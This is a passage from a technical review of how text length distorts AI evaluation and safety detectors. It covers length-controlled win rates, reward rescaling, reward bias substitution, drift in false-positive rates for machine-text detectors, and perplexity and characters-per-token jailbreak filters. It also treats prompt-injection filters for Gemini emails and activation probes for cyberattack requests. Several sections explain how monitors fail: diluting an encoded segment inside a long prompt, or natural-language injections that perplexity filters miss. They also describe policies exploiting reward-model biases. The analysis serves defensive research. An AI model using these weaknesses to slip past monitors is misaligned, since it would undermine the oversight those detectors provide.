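AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare a language model's answers with those of a baseline model, and a model can raise its win rate by writing more. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds of a win = θ + φ·tanh(ΔL/s) + ψ·d.

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and d is the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function levels off, so the length term is only slightly larger for a very long answer than for a long one. To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities. For example, a model that wins 60% of comparisons has log-odds of about 0.41. If length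 adds 0.30 to the log-odds on every prompt, the adjusted win rate is about 53%.

The adjustment can be large. Zhang and colleagues report that, before preference training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw win rate of 7.1% and a length-controlled win rate of 14.0%. The adjustment can also change rankings. Of two methods for selecting that model's training data, one had the higher raw win rate (7.6% versus 6.6%), but the other had the higher length-controlled rate (12.4% versus 12.1%).

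Fein and colleagues used this measure to check whether their correction helped reward models choose better answers. For four models, the answers chosen after correction won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons with those chosen before it. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, they won 46.2%, so the correction made its choices worse even though it reduced the length correlation within prompts.

The regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If a model's answers are longer because they explain more, some of the explanation's effect on the score is attributed to φ, and setting the length term to zero removes it. Fein and colleagues also point out that the adjustment is fitted across all prompts. It may rank models well on a leaderboard and still be wrong about which of several answers to a single prompt is better.

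### Rescaling rewards during reinforcement learning

The usual way to control length during reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. Li and colleagues argue that this creates a shortcut, because the policy can always increase its reward by writing shorter answers, regardless of their quality. The policy is most likely to take this shortcut when all the answers in a group have similar rewards, since length then determines which ones training reinforces. In their experiments, answers quickly became shorter at every penalty strength they tried, and task performance became much worse.

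Their alternative, group-relative reward rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

R′ = R / (1 + α·L/L̄).

L̄ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt, so an answer of a given length is penalized less on a hard problem that needs long answers. With α = 0.33, the setting Li and colleagues chose, the factor is 0.86 for an answer of half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average. A useless answer with a reward near zero gains almost nothing by being short. The rule requires nonnegative rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a smaller factor would favor the longer answer, so they first convert the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1.

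Of two answers with equal rewards, the rule always gives the shorter one the higher R′, so it isn't meant to be neutral on length. This can offset a reward model's preference for length or overcorrect for it. As α increases, the factor approaches L̄/(α·L), which amounts to dividing by length. With α = 1, answers became much shorter and the model improved little over its starting point. Li and colleagues required that an average-length answer with the highest reward in its group still score at least the group's average after rescaling. They chose the largest α that consistently met this condition in a short trial, giving 99.9% of cases as an example of "consistently".

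On Arena-Hard-Auto, Qwen3-4B scored 85.9 with the rule and 85.8 with ordinary GRPO, while its average answer shrank from 2,374 to 1,377 tokens. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B improved from 53.5 to 55.8 with answers less than half as long. On MATH-500, the seven-billion-parameter model reached 94.0%, 1.9 points more than with ordinary GRPO, and its solutions averaged 1,764 tokens, about a third as long. The same model scored slightly lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 41.6 instead of 42.4.

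### When penalizing length strengthens another bias

A scorer can have several biases, and removing one may lead a policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They tested it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted k points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with k set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

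| Measure | No penalty (k = 0) | Strongest penalty (k = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free form | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and it didn't become significantly more likely to abandon an answer to agree with a user. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so reinforcement learning in general wasn't the cause.

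Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favor confident answers. To see how this could work, suppose the reward adds 1 point per standard deviation of length and 1 point per standard deviation of confidence, both normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with correlation c. With a drift penalty of λ = 1, ideal training raises average confidence by 1 + c standard deviations, or by 1 if a correction removes the reward for length. If longer answers tend to hedge more, so that c = −0.5, the correction increases the rise in confidence from 0.5 to 1. If c = 0, the correction has no effect on confidence.

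The experiment used only one small policy model and one reward model. The penalty was a fixed amount rather than an estimate of that reward model's bias, so it may have penalized length too heavily. The results show that the penalty caused both the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy, but not that the two are linked. Shorter answers might be less accurate simply because the model does less reasoning before it commits to an answer.

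Other biases may also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, although it did not do so significantly in the training experiment.

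### What a correction must show

A lower correlation between score and length isn't enough to show that a method has removed length bias, because better answers may really be longer. The test data have to vary length and quality independently, for example by including concise and wordy versions of both correct and incorrect answers. Fein and colleagues' mathematics test nearly does this, but it lengthens only the correct solutions, so it can't show whether a scorer gives extra credit to a wordy wrong answer.

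A correction should be judged on accuracy as well as bias, since a scorer that gave random numbers would have no length bias. After correction, DeBERTa preferred the correct solution 46.6% of the time when it was wordy and 45.8% when it was concise. The bias was almost gone, but the model still did no better than chance. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a better example of success. On the same test, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% on wordy solutions and stayed at about 81% on concise ones.

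Even a well-designed fixed test can't predict what happens when a policy trains against the corrected scorer. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, but different starting language models. The correction succeeds in the first case. In the second, it improves the answers but strengthens a different bias. In the third, it strengthens a different bias without improving the answers, and in the fourth, it overcorrects. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help tell the cases apart. The confidence calculation illustrates why, since the outcome depends on c, a property of the starting model's answers that doesn't appear in the test data.

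They recommend using the corrected scorer to select answers from, or to train, at least two unrelated language models, then measuring the answers' quality, length, confidence and flattery. Developers should also report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores, because halving every score doesn't change the rankings but affects training in the same way as doubling λ.

None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed met this standard. Five, including Fein and colleagues' method and local regression, reduced true quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved a policy's answers, but their papers didn't report enough about other biases. The papers on the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on a policy's answers. Even a correction that passed every recommended check could strengthen a bias that nobody measured.

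## How sums and averages of token scores change with length

A reward model learns its length bias from training data, but the output of a detector that sums or averages token scores can depend on length through arithmetic alone.

### Why detectors average instead of adding

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigned to it. With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats, and a token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3 nats. Suppose ordinary texts average 3 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between texts of 200 tokens. (Janga and Zhan measured 3.46 and 0.42 for human passages of that length.) The total surprise of a 200-token text then averages 600 nats, with a standard deviation of 80, and a detector needs a threshold of about 786 nats to flag the 1% of texts with the highest totals.

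At 400 tokens, the average total is 1,200 nats. A text of that length stays below the 786-nat threshold only if it averages less than 1.97 nats per token. That is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, even if per-token averages vary as much among long texts as among short ones, so the detector would flag more than 99% of 400-token texts. It would flag half of all 262-token texts.

Detectors of machine-written text flag unusually low surprise, so using the sum makes them more likely to flag short texts than long ones. A threshold set to flag the lowest 1% of totals at 200 tokens is about 414 nats. An ordinary human text of 100 tokens totals about 300 nats, so the detector flags it. A machine-written text of 400 tokens passes even if it averages only 2 nats per token, because its total is 800 nats.

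Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives an average of 3 nats for texts of any length, as long as later tokens are as surprising as earlier ones. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) scores text this way to find out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike a model's training data. It also takes confidence scores designed for ordinary classifiers and averages them over the steps of a generated sentence. Perplexity ranks texts in the same order as average surprise.

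### How the false-positive rate drifts

Averaging keeps the expected score the same at every length, but the spread of scores still changes with length. Janga and Zhan derive how this affects a threshold. They define the score as the average of n token values, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ in legitimate text. Neighboring tokens are related, so n tokens carry only as much information as ρn independent ones, where ρ is at most 1. The average therefore has a standard deviation of σ/√(ρn), and they assume it is roughly normally distributed.

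For a false-positive rate of α per document at length n₀, the threshold has to be

τ = μ + z·σ/√(ρn₀),

where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top share α of a normal distribution (2.33 for 1%). At another length n, the same threshold lies z·√(n/n₀) standard deviations above the mean. The false-positive rate there is

α(n) = 1 − Φ(z·√(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both σ and ρ cancel, so the drift depends only on the ratio of the two lengths.

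A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate gives 5.0% at half the calibration length and 12.2% at a quarter. At twice the length it gives 0.05%, and at four times the length about two in a million. If the mean for legitimate text is stable, averaging therefore produces too many false alarms on short texts and very few on long ones.

The table compares the formula with Janga and Zhan's results for Binoculars and the log-probability detector at all six lengths, again with thresholds set for 5% at 200 tokens. The passages came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews. The log-probability detector flags passages with a high average log-probability as machine-written.

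| Tokens | Formula, stable mean | Binoculars | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 30% | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 26% | 21.9% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Binoculars follows the formula loosely. Its rate at 100 tokens is well above the prediction, possibly because the mix of texts changed. News made up a third of the shorter passages but only 102 of the 4,102 200-token human passages, so the threshold came from a set with almost no news. Janga and Zhan tested nothing above 200 tokens, so the very low rates that the formula predicts for long texts are unconfirmed.

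### Why the two detectors drift in opposite directions

The log-probability detector flags fewer short texts because its mean isn't stable. If μ(n) is the mean for legitimate texts of length n, the threshold lies

z·√(n/n₀) + √(ρn)·(μ(n₀) − μ(n))/σ

standard deviations above it. For Binoculars, the average human score was 0.899 at every length, so the second term is zero. For the log-probability detector, the human average fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, which makes the second term positive and lowers the false-positive rate.

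The threshold at 200 tokens is −3.46 + 1.645 × 0.42, or about −2.77. Human scores at 10 tokens have a standard deviation of 1.37, more than three times the 0.42 at 200 tokens, but their average is so much lower that the threshold is still about two standard deviations above it. From these figures, Janga and Zhan calculate that about 2.5% of human passages of 10 tokens reach the threshold, and the measured rate is 1.0%. Machine-written passages of 10 tokens average −5.35 with a standard deviation of 1.15, so by the same calculation only about 1% of them reach it.

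The average probably falls because the passages are the openings of longer texts. A language model has little context for the first few tokens, and in a 10-token passage every token is near the start. Binoculars may largely cancel out a difficulty that both of its language models share.

A filter for abnormal text would use the same averages but flag high surprise instead of low. If it were set to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens, its threshold would be about 4.15 nats per token. Human passages of 10 tokens average 5.48 nats, and the normal approximation implies that the filter would flag about 83% of them. The same high averages make short human texts unlikely to be mistaken for machine writing.

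### When averaging hurts long texts

Averaging over more tokens removes random variation between tokens. It doesn't remove a difference that runs through a whole document, such as the technical vocabulary of a patent. Suppose one genre of legitimate text has its own mean, m. The threshold then lies

√(ρn)·(τ − m)/σ

standard deviations above the genre's mean. If m is below τ, this number grows with length and the false-positive rate approaches zero. If m is above τ, the number is negative and becomes more so, and the rate approaches 100%.

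The earlier example shows how close two such genres can be. Ordinary texts average 3 nats per token with a standard deviation of 0.4 at 200 tokens, so a 1% threshold on the average lies at 3.93. If all of that spread is token noise, the false-positive rates are:

| Genre's average surprise | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 800 tokens | 3,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 nats | 12% | 1% | near 0 | near 0 |
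| 3.8 nats | 44% | 37% | 26% | 10% |
| 4.1 nats | 58% | 66% | 80% | 96% |

Under these assumptions, a genre's mean is above the threshold exactly when the detector flags more than half of its texts. Janga and Zhan found large differences between genres, but no genre had more than half of its texts flagged. With a log-probability threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate across all 50-token passages, the rate was 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. If these genres' means didn't change with length, longer texts from both would cause fewer false alarms.

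### Adding differences between documents to the formula

The drift formula treats all legitimate texts as samples from one source. A more realistic version gives each document its own mean, which differs from μ by a random amount with standard deviation ω. The variance of the score becomes ω² + σ²/(ρn), and only the second part shrinks with length. If κ is the share of the variance at length n₀ that comes from differences between documents, the false-positive rate is

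α(n) = 1 − Φ(z / √(κ + (1 − κ)·n₀/n)).

When κ is zero, the formula reduces to Janga and Zhan's. When κ is 0.5, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate at the calibration length gives a rate of 7.1% at a quarter of that length and 0.16% at four times that length. The rate never falls below 0.05%, however long the texts are. The remaining false alarms come from documents whose own mean score is above the threshold, so scoring more of such a document makes a false alarm more likely.

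Janga and Zhan's measurements allow a rough estimate of κ. The standard deviation of human log-probability scores was 1.37 at 10 tokens and 0.42 at 200. If token noise were the only source of spread, it would have fallen to 0.31. Fitting both parts of the variance to the two measured values gives an ω of about 0.29, so differences between documents would account for about half of the variance at 200 tokens. The estimate assumes that opening tokens vary no more than later ones, and the shortage of news at 200 tokens also affects it.

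Differences between documents also limit how much extra length can reduce misses. From the scores at 200 tokens, Janga and Zhan estimate that the log-probability detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. That calculation assumes all the variation shrinks with length. Fitting the machine-written passages in the same way gives an ω of about 0.39, while the human and machine averages differ by only 0.46 at 200 tokens. If that difference stayed the same in longer texts, detection would level off just below 50%. The limit could be higher, because the difference grew from 0.13 at 10 tokens and may keep growing.

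### Short human texts in a second experiment

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on RAID, a benchmark of human and machine texts from eight domains. For each detector, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on half of the unaltered human documents and checked it on the other half. They then cut a fifth of the source texts to 50, 100 and 200 words, shortening both human and machine texts to avoid comparing short machine texts with long human ones.

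RADAR, a classifier trained in competition with a paraphrasing model, flagged 24% of machine texts at full length and 74% at 50 words. At the same threshold, it flagged about 1% of human texts at full length and 61% at 50 words. The gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate shrank from 23 points to 13, so it was worse at telling human and machine texts apart at 50 words. If people had written half of the 50-word texts, 45% of RADAR's flags would be false positives. RADAR's score isn't an average of token probabilities, so the drift formula doesn't explain this result.

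Fast-DetectGPT, which uses token probabilities, kept its false-positive rate at 1% on 50-word texts, but its detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. Like the log-probability detector, it missed more short texts without raising more false alarms.

Shill and Nandi also report that Binoculars was stable at all lengths, which is hard to reconcile with Janga and Zhan's results. Shill and Nandi's shortest texts were several times longer than 10 tokens, but Janga and Zhan found a clear drift even at 50 and 100 tokens. One possible explanation is that RAID's eight domains differ more from each other, which would raise κ. With κ = 0.9, a 1% threshold drifts only to about 2% at a quarter of the calibration length. Neither experiment tested this.

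### Perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar text

A perplexity filter can also miss unfamiliar text because such text isn't always more surprising to the model. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarize BBC articles and then gave it other kinds of text. They tested how well the perplexity of its summaries separated unfamiliar inputs from new BBC articles. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.91 for forum posts and dialogues, but only 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The model tended to be more confident about its summaries of these than about its summaries of BBC articles. For a translation model, the AUC ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 across nine test sets.

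Longer outputs wouldn't necessarily help. If unfamiliar texts have a lower average perplexity than familiar ones, the reduced noise in longer outputs makes the wrong order more consistent and pushes the AUC further below 0.5.

Newer language models haven't removed the problem. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with encoded ones, such as those in a simple cipher, using small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Perplexity alone didn't separate the two groups clearly. The paper instead uses a different average, the number of characters per token.

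### Characters per token

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has single tokens for strings that were common in its training data, so it splits ordinary English into fairly long tokens and encoded text into many short ones. In one of Zychlinski and Kainan's examples, 613 characters of English take 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters per token, while the same passage in cipher takes 294 tokens, an average of 2.1.

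Their filter flags a prompt if its average is below a threshold, which ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 across the four tokenizers they tested. It classified 99.7% to 99.9% of about 120,000 ordinary and encoded prompts correctly. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts, so these figures may be slightly too high.

Zychlinski and Kainan also plotted the share of prompts flagged at each length, and concluded that the filter works from about three tokens upwards. Short texts are less of a problem for this filter than for the machine-text detectors because the two averages are so far apart. The average log-probability scores of human and machine texts differ by only about one standard deviation at 200 tokens.

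Long prompts that are only partly encoded are harder to detect. If 50 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt average 2.1 characters each and the rest average 4.8, the overall average is about 4.7 and the filter misses the encoded part. Here averaging dilutes the signal, so it causes misses in long texts rather than false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan's solution is to apply the filter to short sliding windows, but this gives a long harmless text many more chances to cause a false alarm.

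Genre offset is a problem with other writing systems. The filter was much worse at distinguishing encoded text from ordinary text in languages such as Chinese and Arabic. If text in one of these languages averages fewer characters per token than the threshold, the filter will flag nearly every long text in it. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, to recognize these scripts first. In terms of the formula, they treat the languages as separate genres, since more text would not correct the offset.

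### Averaged embeddings and distance scores

Ren and colleagues had more success with embeddings, vectors that represent a text's content. They averaged a model's final-layer vectors over all the tokens of a text, a step known as mean pooling, to get one vector x per text. They then calculated the mean m and covariance Σ of these vectors for the training texts and scored a new text by its Mahalanobis distance,

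D = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m).

The covariance Σ describes how much the training vectors vary in each direction, so a deviation counts more where they vary little. When Ren and colleagues applied this to the summaries, the AUC for the CNN and Daily Mail articles rose to 0.944.

Length can affect this distance by changing the spread of the vectors, as it does for a single score, but the effect adds up across dimensions. Suppose an embedding has 100 independent dimensions and all its variation is token noise. At the calibration length, D averages 100 and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 136. In texts half as long, the variance in every dimension doubles, so D averages 200 and the detector flags more than 99% of them. The same change in length raised the rate for a single score only to 5%. Even if half of the variance in every dimension came from differences between documents, D would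 average 150 and the detector would flag about three quarters of the shorter texts. By this mechanism alone, texts longer than those in the calibration set would hardly ever cause a false alarm.

Length can also move the center of the embeddings. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) found that text encoders, the models that produce embeddings, treat a lengthened document as different in meaning from the original. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, described a related effect called length collapse, in which embeddings of longer texts tend to cluster together, so the embeddings of long and short texts follow different distributions.

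To measure the effect, Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and compared their embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. As the length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average similarity between two comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with a DeBERTa encoder and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With a third encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

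These changes were large enough to produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu reported that comments by conservatives became more alike after late 2022, while those by liberals changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of that difference between the groups remained.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Zhou and colleagues attribute the clustering to the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens and, in their account, smooths out more of the variation in meaning as the input gets longer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the cause is pooling varied content, and that length matters mainly because longer texts tend to be more varied. For a text of k sentences, let C be the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between its sentences. They prove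 that the average distance between the sentences and their pooled vector is

1 − √(1 − C·(k − 1)/k).

With ten sentences and C = 0.4, the pooled vector's average distance from them is 0.2. With C = 0.1, it is about 0.05. Real encoders don't simply average sentence vectors, but on groups of ten sentences from scientific papers, the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88.

Gao and colleagues also prove that pooling random vectors from a collection brings the results closer together. The guaranteed effect is small for distances based on dot products, where the average distance among n vectors falls by at most a fraction 1/n. The effect on cosine similarity can be much larger, because averaging cancels the vectors' differences and leaves what they have in common. If token vectors have an average cosine similarity of c, both within and between texts, the averages of two sets of k vectors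 have a similarity of about kc/(1 + (k − 1)c). With c = 0.1, this is 0.53 for ten vectors and 0.92 for a hundred.

Liu and Shu's experiment can't settle the dispute, since a comment cut to 150 words contains more sentences, and probably more varied ones, than the same comment cut to 10. For an anomaly detector, the cause may matter less than the effect on its scores, which depends on how it measures distance. With DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments lay closer to the average direction of all comments, so a score based on the angle from that direction would make short texts look abnormal.

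Subtracting the average vector first is a common correction, but it changes which texts risk being flagged. After this step, the DeBERTa similarities were 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each formed a separate group away from the center. Liu and Shu studied similarity, not anomaly detection, but a detector that measured distance from that center would tend to flag both groups.

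## Why taking the highest-scoring window flags more long texts

Many guards avoid dilution by using a document's highest window score, so a single window above the threshold flags the whole document. But each additional window is another chance for a legitimate document to be flagged, so false positives rise with length.

### From a rate per window to a rate per document

Suppose a guard flags a share a of legitimate windows, and a legitimate document has m windows with independent scores. Each window passes with probability 1 − a, so all of them pass with probability (1 − a)^m. The false-positive rate per document is therefore

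1 − (1 − a)^m.

| False-positive rate per window | 20 windows | 100 windows | 1,000 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When m·a is well below 1, the chance of a false alarm is close to m·a, so doubling the length roughly doubles the false alarms. A median-length contract in the CUAD collection has 13 windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would give it a 12% chance of a false alarm.

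Developers can also set the threshold on whole documents. A threshold that flags a share A of the calibration documents flags a share 1 − (1 − A)^k of legitimate documents k times as long. A 1% rate becomes 2.0% at twice the calibration length and 0.5% at half. Averaging has the opposite effect, since the same changes in length gave 0.05% and 5.0% under Janga and Zhan's formula.

The rule also makes detectors look better at catching attacks in long documents. Suppose a detector misses a planted instruction 20% of the time when it scores that window alone. It misses the whole document only if every other window passes too. With 99 harmless windows, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the miss rate falls to 7.4%. The extra detections are false alarms elsewhere in the document, so the detector is no better at recognizing the instruction itself.

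### Correlated windows

Windows from one document aren't independent, since they share an author, a subject and a format. *ByteMark* (2026) describes a similar problem in detecting watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in machine-written text. When the tokenizer that produced a text is unknown, a detector can test several and accept a match from any of them. In the paper's two extreme cases, extra tests don't raise the false-positive rate if they always raise false alarms on the same texts, and they raise it by the full amount if they are independent. With six tokenizers, the measured rate was close to the value for independent tests.

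Window scores probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose they are normally distributed and half of their variance comes from differences between documents, so that two windows of the same document have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of windows is the number of independent ones that would give the same false-positive rate. At 1% per window:

| Windows | Rate if independent | Rate with correlation 0.5 | Effective number of windows |
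|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 10% | 11 |
| 100 | 63% | 23% | 27 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 48% | 65 |

Correlation concentrates the flagged windows in fewer documents, while their average number stays at one per 100-window document. In this example, an ordinary 100-window document has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but one whose shared component is a standard deviation above average has a 67% chance. A law firm with an unusual house style could have most of its long contracts flagged while the overall rate stayed at 23%.

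Overlap also makes window scores correlated. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Chinese text, uses 512-token windows that start 256 or 410 tokens apart, depending on the detector. Starting a window every 256 tokens nearly doubles the number of windows, but neighboring windows share half their tokens, so the effective number of independent windows rises by less. The benchmark averages the window scores, so the extra windows don't add chances of a false alarm the way they would under the any-window rule.

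### How fast the highest score grows

The expected highest score also rises with the number of windows. If legitimate windows have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected highest score is 0 for one window, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of single windows, is below the expected highest score for 100 windows.

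This growth roughly follows √(2 ln m). The chance that a normal score exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2), so m windows produce on average at most m·e^(−t²/2) scores above t. That bound equals 1 when t = √(2 ln m) and drops quickly beyond it, so the highest score is rarely much larger. A short proof shows that the expected maximum M can't exceed this value. For any positive s, e^(sM) is at most the sum of e^(sX) over all m scores X, and each term averages e^(s²/2). Taking logarithms gives

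E[M] ≤ (ln m)/s + s/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln m), where it equals √(2 ln m). The proof doesn't use independence, so correlated windows obey the same limit. The limit is somewhat loose, at 3.03 for 100 windows and 3.72 for 1,000.

Even this slow growth matters when the threshold is fixed. Going from 100 windows to 1,000 raises the expected maximum by only 0.73 standard deviations, but few scores lie near the threshold to begin with, and the shift moves many more across it. A modestly higher threshold for longer documents could offset the shift, but it would miss weaker attacks.

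The highest score would also grow faster with length if extreme scores were more common than in a normal distribution. For example, if the chance of exceeding t fell only as e^(−t), the highest score would grow roughly as ln m, adding about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. Text with occasional oddities, such as a long web address in a plain letter, may have scores more like this.

### Windowed perplexity

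*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) compared the two rules for perplexity filters, using small language models that are long outdated. One filter averaged surprise over the whole prompt. The other split the prompt into 10-token chunks and flagged it if any chunk was too surprising. The paper set each filter's threshold at the highest value found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary language, so neither filter flagged any of those requests.

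They then ran both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. Averaged over five language models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Switching to the windowed filter raised the false-positive rate from 5.7% to 16.2% with Guanaco, but lowered it from 4.4% to 2.5% with ChatGLM.

A windowed filter can flag fewer prompts here because its threshold was the highest score of any chunk in AdvBench. This threshold partly accounts for the number of windows, but only for prompts about as long as those in the calibration set. The averages mix instructions of all lengths, so they don't show what share of the false alarms came from longer prompts.

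The whole-prompt and windowed filters both caught practically all of the original attack strings, which were gibberish. When the researchers modified the attacks to look less surprising, the whole-prompt filter missed almost all of them, while the windowed filter missed about 20%.

Google tested a similar filter on emails that an AI assistant retrieves for its user. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the filter averages surprise within each window and uses the highest average as the email's score. The harmless test set was 1,000 spam emails without planted instructions. A window of 20 tokens worked best, catching 90.5% of gibberish attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% per email. Shi and colleagues chose that window size on their test data, so the figure may be slightly optimistic.

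At the same 1% rate, the perplexity filter caught none of the attacks written in natural language. Taking the highest window score prevents ordinary text from diluting the score of an unusual passage, but it can't help if no window looks unusual.

Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and could cause many false positives. Length makes this worse under the any-window rule, because a long report is more likely than a short email to contain at least one equation or link. Even without such content, a threshold that flags 1% of legitimate emails would flag about 10% of legitimate documents ten times as long, according to the formula for whole documents.

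### Gemini's probes on prompts of nearly a million tokens

Google's work on activation probes has the largest jump in length between calibration and testing. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples, none of them long. They chose each threshold on a separate set of short prompts, counting a false positive on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. They tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. To make these prompts, they added code from public repositories to short requests, some harmless and some harmful.

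The probes differ mainly in how they combine token scores:

- The linear mean probe averages them.
- The moving-average probe replaces each token's score with half that score plus half the previous moving average, then takes the highest value.
- An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens. It has several heads, each with its own weights, and adds up their results.
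- MultiMax takes the highest token score for each head and adds these up.
- Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted average over every run of 10 tokens and takes the highest.

The first two columns of results are false-positive rates per prompt on ordinary traffic, and the last two are miss rates.

| Probe | False positives, short | False positives, long | Misses, short | Misses, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
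| Linear mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The two linear probes give the clearest comparison because both are trained with a plain average of token scores. Their false-positive rates are almost the same on short prompts. On long prompts, the probe that scores by the average misses nearly every attack. The probe that scores by the maximum catches nearly all of them, but it flags harmless prompts 13 times as often as it does on short prompts.

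The formula for whole documents can convert these changes into an effective number of short prompts. For the moving-average probe, the rise from 1.01% to 13.55% is what the formula predicts if a long prompt contains 14 independent short ones. The number is 27 for MultiMax, 153 for its 20-head version and 1.8 for rolling attention. The short attack prompts have fewer than 10,000 tokens, so if the short harmless prompts are similar in length, the long prompts are at least 90 times as long. For most of these probes, the rate therefore rises less than the formula predicts for independent text, as we would expect from correlation within a prompt.

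MultiMax drifts so much partly because it adds up the highest score from each head. Each of these scores tends to rise as the prompt gets longer, and the sum includes all of the increases. If the heads were independent, doubling their number would double the total increase but raise the spread of the sum by only about 40%. The 20-head version caught every long attack, but this means little because it also flagged 82.14% of harmless prompts. That rate may not be typical, since results for MultiMax probes varied widely between training runs.

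In Kramár and colleagues' table, ordinary attention probes produce no false positives on long prompts and miss 87.88% of attacks. An analysis that weights errors differently gives similar rates, 0.00% and 92.21%. These results contradict the paper's claim, made when introducing MultiMax, that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs. They do fit another stated reason for using MultiMax, which is that a hard maximum prevents dilution.

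An attention probe can dilute a signal because its weights must sum to 1. One head's output is

Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ),

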